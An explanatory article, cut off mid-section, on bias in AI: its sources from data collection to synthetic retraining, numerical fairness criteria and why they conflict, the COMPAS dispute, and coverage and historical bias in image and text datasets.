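# Bias in AI from raw data to synthetic training data: sources, measurement and mitigation

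## What bias means and where it can enter

Most artificial intelligence systems today learn from examples. A bank's model uses past loans to learn which applicants tend to repay, and a language model uses large amounts of text to learn which word is likely to come next. Such systems can treat people unequally even when nobody intended it. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays groups of people, when someone judges that difference unfair. For example, a system might give Black applicants a lower chance of a loan or portray every nurse as a woman.

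Concern about bias goes back to the early days of AI. Abeba Birhane's 2026 entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science begins its history with Joseph Weizenbaum, who built an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s and argued that computerised banking lets large institutions entrench existing structures. Birhane writes that the subject had become its own academic field by the late 1990s. In a 1996 paper, Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished bias that comes from social institutions, bias that comes from technical constraints, and bias that emerges only once people use a system. Since then, AI systems have begun to write text and make images as well as sort applications, and developers now train some of them on other models' output.

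*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) uses two invented cases to show how little we learn from the common explanation that a system is biased because its data is biased. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the training data includes too few women having heart attacks, so she adds more such records and retrains the model, and its performance on women improves. In the second, a co-worker who is hiring lab technicians trains a model to judge candidates from their résumés, using people's ratings of candidates as the answers to learn. The model marks women as suitable much less often than men. He also adds many more women to the dataset, but this doesn't change the results.

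The fault in the hiring model came from the ratings in its training data. If the raters marked women down, adding more women to the dataset also adds more lowered ratings, so the model only learns the raters' habits more accurately.

Suresh and Guttag also state this formally. X stands for the qualities one would like to know about people, and Y for what one would like to predict, here real skill at lab work. Nobody can observe either directly. A sampling function, s, picks some people out of the population. Two measuring functions, r and t, turn X and Y into what the dataset contains, X′ (the lines on a résumé) and Y′ (a rating). The builder wants a function from X to Y but gets one from X′ to Y′. Collecting more data changes s but not r or t, so it can fix a sample with too few women but not a rating that understates their skill. To fix the rating, the co-worker needs a better measurement,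 perhaps a practical test of lab work.

The first fix, adding more records of women, also helps only if the hospital diagnosed those women correctly. If its doctors had overlooked many heart attacks in women, the new records would list those patients as healthy, and the researcher would unknowingly have the same problem as in the hiring example. Suresh and Guttag give no table of problems and matching fixes because it would suggest that a complete set of solutions exists.

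### Statistical bias and social bias

In statistics, bias means that an estimate is systematically off. A scale that reads two kilos heavy for everyone is biased in this sense, though it treats nobody unfairly. Much confusion comes from mixing up this meaning with the social one.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes statistical bias from societal bias. It defines statistical bias as any systematic mismatch between the data used to train a model and the world as it currently is. Sampling can cause this mismatch. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lent to them, so its records hold no outcomes for the applicants it turned away. Measurement error can also cause it, and is especially harmful when it is larger for one group. For example, immigrant communities, at least in the past, borrowed more through informal channels,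 so bank loan records alone can understate how reliably their members repay.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that even when the sample is representative and every measurement is right, the data may still record objectionable social structures. They call this societal bias and use crime as an example. Arrests are a poor measure of crime wherever police watch some groups more closely than others, which is a statistical fault even if its cause is social. A perfect measure of crime would remove that fault, but in their view the data would still be biased in a moral sense, because crime rates themselves reflect social conditions and the way the law defines a crime.

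The average Black American has less wealth and a lower income than the average white American. A lending model that uses accurate financial records, with no access to anyone's race, may therefore give Black applicants lower scores on average. If past discrimination produced the gap in wealth, a bank that acts on the scores may carry that injustice forward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* sets out this argument, which the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls compounding injustice. Hellman claims only that the bank has a moral reason not to compound the injustice, and that other reasons can outweigh it.

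Suresh and Guttag call this source of harm historical bias and say it arises "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled". More data of the same kind won't remove it, because a larger accurate sample still reflects an unequal world. A developer can deliberately over-sample or under-sample so that the model learns from a different distribution. That distribution won't match the real world, so the developer has to decide what it should look like.

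Some writers use "bias" as a descriptive term, without implying a moral fault. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), a work on search engines and recommender systems, treats bias as a fact about a system and fairness as the moral question. In this usage, some biases are unfair, some are morally irrelevant, and some are deliberate corrections for other biases. The distinction is useful because it requires a writer to argue separately that a given difference is wrong.

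### Harms of allocation and of representation

Bias in AI can cause two kinds of harm, which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach named in a 2017 conference paper. Harms of allocation arise when a system distributes opportunities or resources, such as jobs or credit, unfairly between groups, for example when a hiring model turns women away. Harms of representation arise when a system shows a group in a less favourable light than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. For example, an image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men may affect what people believe about who becomes a doctor, even though it denies no one a job. This example comes from *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), which also describes a search engine that returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls".

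Researchers have often assumed that stereotypes in a model lead to harms of allocation without checking the link. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave harms of allocation as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce such harms. Others measured stereotypes in a model on the grounds that they might later affect résumé screening, but did not measure that effect. Blodgett and colleagues think stereotypes are worth studying as harms in their own right. That seems a sounder justification, because a stereotyping score does not show how a model affects hiring.

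For models that write text, harms of representation need finer definitions. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, define three behaviours that cause them:

- Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and makes some trait a mark of truly belonging to the group. The trait can be flattering.
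- Demeaning also sets a group apart, and lowers it, without making the trait a test of membership.
- Erasure denies or flattens real differences, as in the statement that bisexuality does not exist.

Corvi and colleagues distinguish all three behaviours from the harm itself, which they say occurs in the world, where the output helps to entrench a harmful social hierarchy and may change what people believe or how they feel. A test that examines only a model's outputs can observe the behaviour but cannot measure how far readers then change their minds.

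The heart-attack detector works worse for women, which *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) classes as a quality-of-service harm. This doesn't fit comfortably into either of the two original categories. If a missed heart attack also means missed treatment, women lose a resource as well, so a single system can cause several of these harms at once.

### The stages from raw data to retraining

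Suresh and Guttag find seven sources of harm on the way from the world to a working system. Some of them have little to do with data, so the slogan "bias in, bias out" explains only part of the problem. Their names for these sources fit most of the stages below, although they had simpler pipelines in mind. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) lists the additional steps for models that produce text or images, including pretraining and training on human feedback.

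Bias can first enter during collection, when developers gather records, text or images from databases, sensors, users and the web. Historical bias enters at this stage through the state of the world that the data record. Representation bias also enters here, when the data contain too little about some of the people the system will serve. This can happen even if a sample matches the population exactly, because a small group may supply too few examples to learn from.

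At the labelling stage, each example gets the answer the model should learn, such as "repaid" or "suitable", from people or existing records. The label is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one wants to know. Measurement bias arises when the proxy is a poor substitute, especially when it is worse for one group than for another. The hiring model's ratings are an example.

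Developers then filter the collection to remove material they don't want, including text that an automatic classifier scores as toxic. If the classifier mistakes harmless writing by or about a minority for abuse, the filter deletes it, which can create representation bias in a corpus that had covered the group well. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), a critique of a widely used toxicity scorer, stresses that filtering happens before any model exists, so the model can't learn from the deleted text. If developers later evaluate the model with the same scorer, they won't see its errors in either the filtering or the evaluation.

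Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text or images from a large corpus. Two of Suresh and Guttag's sources of bias come from the model and how it learns, and both can enter at this stage. Aggregation bias arises when one model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. In their example, which uses social media posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, a general-purpose tool may mistake a local rapper's lyric for a threat. Learning bias arises when a modelling choice widens differences in performance, for instance when the training objective rewards average accuracy and errors on a small group barely affect the average.

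After pretraining, developers shape how the model responds to users by post-training it on example answers and on people's ratings of which answers are better. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict the ratings and then use its scores to train the first model further. Suresh and Guttag count the prejudices of paid annotators as measurement bias. The term also fits here, because developers use the preferences of particular raters as a proxy for the quality of an answer.

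Bias can enter when developers test a model and when an institution uses it. Evaluation bias arises when the test data do not represent the people who will use the system, so developers miss the model's poor performance on one group. Deployment bias is a mismatch between the problem developers built the model to solve and how people use its output. For example, courts have used scores designed to predict future crime to help decide how long a sentence should be.

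The last two stages occur when a model's output becomes training data. Synthetic data are training data produced by a model or simulation rather than recorded from the world. The model that produces them is called the generator. When developers train one model on another's outputs, the first is called the student and the second the teacher. The characteristic risk is bias inheritance, in which the generator passes its bias to the model that learns from its output. In the notation above, the generator controls s, r and t together, since it determines who appears in the data, what the data contain about them, and often which label they carry. A developer who asks it for more examples of women may get them without any change in how women are rated.

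Retraining on a model's output repeats the step, and *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) separates two ways of doing it. In one, each round's output trains a fresh copy of the base model, which then generates the data for the next round. In the other, a single model keeps training on its own output. Both can lose rare cases altogether, and both can cause bias amplification, in which the difference between groups becomes larger than in the data the model learned from. Suresh and Guttag had already drawn their pipeline as a cycle, because decisions made with a model change the world that the next dataset records. With synthetic data, a model's output can become training data directly, without first affecting the world.

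### Who decides which differences are unfair

Suppose a lender's model approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants. Careful measurement can establish the gap and often identify the stage that produced it, but it can't establish that the gap is unfair. That is a moral and legal judgement, which depends on what the lender owes its applicants, what caused the difference, and how much weight the cause deserves.

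Researchers largely agree that defining fairness requires a value judgement. Mitchell and colleagues write that any definition of it "necessarily encodes social goals in mathematical formalism". *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) makes the same point about the gap between the world as it is and the world as it should be, since describing the latter requires a philosophical concept. Blodgett and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which behaviours of a system are harmful, in what way, to whom and why, which many of the papers they surveyed had not done. Several numerical criteria of fairness exist, but they conflict with one another in most realistic cases, so choosing among them also requires a value judgement.

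The definition of bias can have legal consequences in the United States. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that falls harder on one group can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. In August 2026 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, announced that it would no longer bring such claims "in any context", including claims over credit. It argued that it had never had the authority to bring them, and that "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". It will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending, but a gap like the imaginary lender's is no longer enough for the FTC to bring a case.

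As American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out, the disparate impact doctrine remains written into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment and which no agency can repeal. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She holds that the Act's test for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A model trained on ratings that reflect a low opinion of women would have trouble passing that test, however many women its builder added to the data.

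## Numerical criteria of fairness and why they conflict

The imaginary lender approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants, so it fails the simplest numerical test of fairness, which compares the two groups' selection rates. The lender might reply that, among applicants who would have repaid, it approved the same share of each group. That is a different test, and a system can pass either one while failing the other.

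In the formulas below, G is a person's group, a or b. Y is 1 if the person really has the property the system should detect, such as repaying a loan, and 0 if not. D is 1 if the system's decision is positive, such as an approval. Many systems first compute a score Z, an estimate of the probability that Y is 1, and then accept everyone whose score is above a cutoff. P(D=1 | G=a) is the share of group a for whom D is 1.

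### Criteria for groups

Equal selection rates, which researchers also call demographic parity or statistical parity, require that

P(D=1 | G=a) = P(D=1 | G=b).

This criterion measures whether both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate, regardless of who would have repaid. A looser version is the four-fifths ratio, from the 1978 hiring guidelines in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). The guidelines generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below that threshold. However, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) called the guidelines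 unconstitutional, but researchers use the ratio as a convention well beyond employment law.

Equal selection rates have an awkward consequence when groups differ in their base rate, the share of people for whom Y is 1. If half of one group and a fifth of the other would repay, a lender with perfect foresight would fail the test. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed two criteria without this consequence in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates (TPR):

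P(D=1 | Y=1, G=a) = P(D=1 | Y=1, G=b).

In other words, does someone who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group? Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people with Y=0, so that false positive rates (FPR) must match too:

P(D=1 | Y=y, G=a) = P(D=1 | Y=y, G=b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalized odds requires both kinds of error to occur equally often in the two groups. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, when the main worry is wrongly refusing people.

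A loan officer looking at a pile of approved applications has a different concern, namely how many of these people will repay. The share who do is the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision. Equal precision, also known as predictive parity, requires that

P(Y=1 | D=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 | D=1, G=b).

Calibration within groups applies the same idea to each score instead of to the final decision:

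P(Y=1 | Z=z, G=a) = P(Y=1 | Z=z, G=b) = z.

If a score is calibrated, about 70 per cent of the people who receive a 0.7 should repay, whichever group they belong to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision. Two groups can have differently distributed scores above the cutoff, and then the accepted members of one group will repay more often on average.

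### Criteria for individuals

These criteria all rely on group averages, which can look fine even when the system treats a particular person badly. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012, requires a system to give similar predictions to similar people. Somebody has to define which people are similar for the task, and much of the disagreement about fairness then becomes disagreement over that definition.

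Counterfactual fairness concerns one person and an imagined change of group. With X for the person's recorded features, the criterion is

P(D_a=1 | X=x, G=a) = P(D_b=1 | X=x, G=a),

where D_a and D_b are the decisions this same person would receive as a member of group a and of group b. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the formal definition, in which the person's background factors, those that neither group membership nor the recorded features cause, stay fixed. Anything that group membership does affect changes along with it. If being a woman made an applicant more likely to attend a women's college, then the college on her résumé may change in the imagined case as well.

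To assess counterfactual fairness, an analyst needs a causal model of what group membership affects, and two analysts with different models can reach different conclusions about the same system. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which proposed the criterion, argues that such a model is needed because purely statistical criteria can't show how the unfairness comes about.

### Why the group criteria conflict

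Take a group of N people with base rate p. The system accepts p × TPR × N people who qualify and (1−p) × FPR × N who don't. Precision gives a second way to write the ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those it accepts, which is (1−PPV)/PPV. Setting the two equal gives

[(1−p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1−PPV)/PPV,

and therefore

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

Chouldechova derived the conflict from this identity, which holds for any set of yes-or-no decisions, whoever makes them. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system accepts no unqualified people or no qualified people.

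Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each group and achieves a precision of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.8 in both.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 400 | 160 |
| All approved applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Approved applicants who would not repay | 100 | 40 |
| Applicants who would not repay | 500 | 800 |
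| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity and equal precision but not equalized odds. Its selection rates are 50 and 20 per cent, a ratio of 0.4, so it also fails the four-fifths rule.

The lender could raise group b's false positive rate to 0.20 by approving 160 people who won't repay alongside the 160 who will, but precision in that group would drop to 0.5. Or it could lower group a's false positive rate to 0.05 and keep precision at 0.8. It would then approve only 125 people from group a, and 20 per cent of those who would repay would get a loan, compared with 80 per cent in group b.

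Kleinberg and colleagues proved a matching result for scores. They require calibration within groups, and also that people with Y=1 have the same average score in both groups, as do people with Y=0. Call these two averages u and v. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so for each group

p = p × u + (1−p) × v, which gives v = [p/(1−p)] × (1−u).

Since u and v are the same for both groups, this can hold for two different values of p only if u is 1 and v is 0, which means the score is perfect. All three conditions can therefore hold only with equal base rates or perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come close to meeting all three only if the data come close to one of these two cases.

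The two proofs appeared within months of each other, but the problem is older. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they can't all hold at once.

### The COMPAS dispute

The modern debate began with COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether defendants were arrested again in the following two years. A positive decision here means a medium or high risk score, which is bad for the defendant. A false positive is a defendant who received such a score but had no new arrest.

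| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that it satisfied predictive parity, and the precision figures are close. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp tested calibration, found that COMPAS passed, and argued that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. Both sides' figures could be correct because they measured different things.

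Chouldechova calls the differences in error rates a direct consequence of using a tool with equal precision on groups with different base rates. This explains why a gap exists, but only part of its size. If COMPAS had had the same precision and true positive rate in both groups, the Black false positive rate would, by the identity, have been about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, because the tool also gave higher scores to a larger share of the Black defendants who did have a new arrest (72 per cent, against 52 per cent of white defendants). Some imbalance was unavoidable with equal precision, but the errors could have been divided differently.

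ProPublica's data also contained a processing error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that it had raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error affects precision but has little effect on false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

COMPAS did much worse on equal precision when ProPublica compared men with women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2 per cent of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of women with high scores. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

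### Does it follow that no system can be fair?

Some people take the theorems to show that a fair system is impossible. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A fair system must satisfy all the main criteria at once.
2. The groups have different base rates.
3. The system does not predict perfectly.
4. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no system can satisfy all the criteria.
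5. Therefore no system can be fair.

Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. proved the fourth step, which follows from the first three. How widely it applies depends on those three steps.

Base rates often differ in the records, but not for every task or every pair of groups. Where they are equal, the criteria need not conflict. However, the example Kleinberg and colleagues give for this case is a system that assigns everyone the same score, which would be no use to a lender.

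Predictions of human behaviour are almost never perfect, but the size of the error matters. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) treat violations of the criteria as matters of degree. They show that, for any score calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of the violations equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups divide between the two outcomes. That measure is about 0.12 for the defendants in ProPublica's tables, where Black defendants made up 66 per cent of those with a new arrest and 55 per cent of the rest. Halving the mean squared error would halve the total. Elzayn and Goldin cite a consistent earlier finding by Bell and colleagues that several criteria can hold approximately in practice, and that better models make this easier. However, violations in opposite directions cancel in the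 sum, so a small total can hide two large violations.

The weakest step in the argument that every system is unfair is the demand that a system satisfy every criterion at once, which the mathematics does not support. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude only that, outside narrow cases, any set of risk scores is open to reasonable criticism for bias, which is a much weaker claim. They add that this is equally true when people assign the scores, so the argument, if it worked, would also show that judges and loan officers are unfair.

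Matsui Smola and Smola offer what looks like a stronger version. They prove that whenever two groups' data differ in any way, a system can pass every test on a finite list and still fail some further test, even with equal base rates. That is a good reason not to treat passing a checklist as proof that a system is fair. But the further test in their proof is a mathematical function built to detect whatever difference remains between the groups, and it may be a difference that no one would consider unjust.

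### Choosing a criterion by the harm at stake

If no system can meet every criterion, one can ask which failure would do the most harm in a given use. Chouldechova examines this question for a simple sentencing policy in which a high-risk score adds a fixed amount to the penalty. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the added amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates, so a gap can remain even when the score is equally precise for both groups. If the added penalty is twelve months, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not.

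A different criterion might suit the same scores if a high score led to help instead of punishment, as with tools that direct support to people on supervision. The people the tool misses would then lose out, so the true positive rate would matter more. The true positive rate also matters most for the hospital's heart-attack detector, because a missed heart attack can kill. There is a strong case for calibration when a person weighs the scores against other evidence, because that person needs a given score to mean the same thing for everyone scored.

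In many cases, however, the harms fall on different people. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a future offender does from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly flagging someone. A person who thinks mainly of future victims will read the COMPAS table differently from someone who thinks mainly of the defendants wrongly held. Choosing a criterion by harm makes that disagreement explicit, which is better than reporting one favourable number, but it doesn't settle whose harm should count for more.

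### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

Equal opportunity, equalized odds, equal precision and calibration all require Y, but in practice an analyst has only the recorded label. The hiring model from the previous section shows how misleading this label can be. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 in each group could do the job. The raters mark all 50 capable men but only 30 of the capable women as suitable, and everyone else as unsuitable.

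A model that reproduces these ratings exactly has a true positive rate of 1, a false positive rate of 0 and a precision of 1 for both sexes. It meets all four criteria and falls under the exception for perfect prediction. Against real ability, however, its true positive rate is 1 for men and 0.6 for women, an equal opportunity gap of 0.4.

Selection rates don't depend on the ratings. Here, 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women are selected, a ratio of 0.6. This shows the difference but not its cause, since these rates would be the same if only 30 of the women could do the job.

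Both sides in the COMPAS dispute had this problem because both measured reoffending by new arrests. Where police watch Black people more closely, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend.

Adjusting the data to equalise base rates may not help either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The result appeared to reach parity by the usual measures, but an absolute disparity of about 10 per cent remained when they measured it with data from an audit study, which compares how employers respond to similar applicants from different groups.

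## Bias in raw data: coverage, history, labels and filters

Sariola and colleagues changed the make-up of their hiring data, but a gap between the groups remained. Whether such a change works depends on what is wrong with the data. The data may contain too little about some people or accurately record an unequal world. Their labels may measure something other than what the developer wants to know, and a filter may delete one group's material more often than another's. Collecting more data of the same kind does little for most of these faults, so asking whether it would help is a fairly good way to tell them apart.

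### Coverage

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs introduced in 2009 and widely used to train image classifiers, is a well-known case of poor coverage, or representation bias. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to estimate which countries its images came from. About 45 per cent of the images they could place came from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. Of the roughly 2 million images they could place among the 9 million in Open Images, a newer collection, nearly a third came from the United States and 60 per cent from six countries in North America and Europe.

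To see how this affects a model, Shankar and colleagues asked paid raters in Hyderabad, India, to find web images for given labels from communities the raters identified with. Models trained on the two collections were far less likely to recognise bridegrooms in these pictures than in the standard test images. The ImageNet model often labelled the bridegrooms in the raters' pictures as chain mail, a kind of armour. Both the raters and the researchers found their pictures with tools that partly rely on image classifiers. The test may therefore be missing pictures that classifiers can't recognise at all, so the true gap may be larger.

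Coverage can be poor in test data too, and then the errors are easy to miss. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined a US government face benchmark, IJB-A, whose designers had aimed for geographic diversity. Only 4.4 per cent of its subjects were darker-skinned women, so a system could misjudge every one of them and still score above 95 per cent. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. On it they ran three commercial classifiers that label a face as male or female, with these error rates:

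| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Face++ did best on darker-skinned men, so skin tone alone can't explain the errors. Picture quality doesn't seem to explain them either. Among the South African members, whose photographs were consistently good, all the Microsoft classifier's mistakes were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. They couldn't check this because none of the companies disclosed that data.

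If gaps in coverage caused the errors, error rates should fall when the training data includes more pictures of the people the classifiers got wrong. Microsoft later collected new training data focused on skin tone, gender and age, and announced that error rates for people with darker skin had fallen by a factor of up to 20. It also improved the classifier at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much the data contributed. The other two companies released new versions too. *Actionable Auditing* retested all three companies' classifiers in August 2018 and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

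The improvement did not spread far beyond the task that the auditors had tested. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Microsoft and Amazon, both publicly audited on gender classification, had gaps of at most half a percentage point between their best and worst groups on that task, but large gaps on others. Clarifai, which had not faced such an audit, still had a gap of 19.1 points between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women.

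More recent tests of face matching, which compares a photograph with a database of known people, have also shown large gaps. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports on tests of the software that British police use to search a national database. At a lower accuracy setting, the false match rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people. These figures do not show the cause of the difference, which could lie in the training data, the cameras or the matching method.

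Text from the web also comes mainly from a few places. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, took 10.3 million English-language websites that include a page about their creators from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages often used to pretrain language models. They identified a country for 6.5 million of the sites. Most of these were from the United States or the United Kingdom, with India third. Three quarters of the 10.3 million belonged to organisations, and the individuals most often had creative or media jobs. The study covered only English pages, so it leaves out people who write solely in other languages, as does the training data for an English-only model.

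A larger crawl would contain more pages from India, which might be enough for a model to learn something it had missed. But the proportions would stay about the same, so a training method that rewards average accuracy would still give those pages little weight. Deliberately collecting material from underrepresented people is a more direct remedy, as with the women's hospital records in Suresh and Guttag's first example.

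### History

Historical bias can remain even when coverage is complete and every record is correct. Microsoft's announcement about its face classifier gives the example of a web search for "CEO", which mostly returned pictures of men at a time when women led fewer than 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. A complete set of photographs of those companies' chief executives would also have shown mostly men.

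Language models learn similar patterns from the contexts in which words appear. Word embeddings, an early technique, give each word a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers can complete analogies by doing arithmetic with these lists. Buolamwini and Gebru describe an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) gave Word2Vec, a popular embedding, the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", and it returned "homemaker".

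Such associations also depend on when people wrote the text. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) cites research that found gender stereotypes in text declined over the last century. A model trained mainly on old books would therefore probably learn stronger stereotypes than one trained on recent writing. Adding more books from the same decades would only make the model reflect those decades more accurately.

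Online material can also misrepresent the present. Guilbeault and colleagues studied how old women and men look in about 1.4 million pictures and videos from Google's image search, YouTube, Flickr, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. Women appeared younger than men on every platform, although according to the US census there is no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. The gap also appeared among celebrities whose real ages are on record, where it can't be the result of viewers guessing women's ages too low. In these images, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. This gap comes from which people the sites picture and at what age.

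The census doesn't publish ages by gender for individual occupations, so Guilbeault and colleagues compared whole industries. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google Images showed men as older. Men were also more likely to appear older than women in better-paid occupations, although the correlation was weak (0.11).

Guilbeault and colleagues found the same association in language models. In GPT-2 Large, which was trained on web text, social roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles). In June 2024 they had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male and female names. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less relevant experience. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés, it gave older men the highest scores,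 though it scored young women above young men. The experiment doesn't show which training data caused this behaviour, but the behaviour is in the same direction as the pattern online.

Pictures can also influence the people who look at them. In another experiment, 459 Americans either searched Google for images of occupations or searched for unrelated things, then estimated the average age of people in those occupations. Participants who had picked an image of a woman for an occupation estimated an age 5.5 years lower than those who had picked an image of a man for the same occupation. If employers form expectations this way, biased images could affect who gets hired and therefore what later datasets record.

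To correct the age distortion, a developer can sample images to match the ages of working women and men in the census. These workers are the reference population, the real population with which a dataset's make-up is compared. But matching the real population of chief executives would preserve the imbalance in their pictures.

### How much of a model's bias the data explain

Researchers have often blamed a model's bias on its training data without measuring the connection, partly because nobody had labelled the people in the largest collections. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a collection of about 400 million images and captions from the web. They used software to find the people, then had three AI models label a sample by perceived gender and by perceived race or ethnicity. They kept the labels on which all three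 models agreed, along with some two-to-one votes on pictures of mixed groups. They then trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to about 200 million people.

Such labels describe appearance, not identity, and human judges often disagree about them. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, two human annotators scored 0.65 with each other on race or ethnicity, and the classifier scored 0.64 with the humans. The classifier was about as reliable as a human annotator, but neither was very reliable.

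About 42 per cent of the people in the collection were men and 35 per cent were women. About 28 per cent were white, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. Race or ethnicity was unclear for more than half. Girrbach and colleagues then selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. The share of men was 57 per cent higher in these images than in the whole collection, the share of Black people was 51 per cent higher, and the share of Middle Eastern people was 206 per cent higher, or about three times as large. The shares of white and East Asian people were both 22 per cent lower.

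Girrbach and colleagues tested how far such patterns carry over into models, using 2,261 social roles such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each role, they selected images that showed only women or only men and had the word in their captions, then calculated the share that showed women. They compared this share with the behaviour of two kinds of model. For CLIP models, which score how well a text and an image match, they measured whether the word matched pictures of women or of men more closely. For Stable Diffusion, which generates images, they requested pictures of each role and counted the women.

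They then fitted a straight line that predicts a role's gender bias in the model from its gender bias in the data. The measure of success is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average role).

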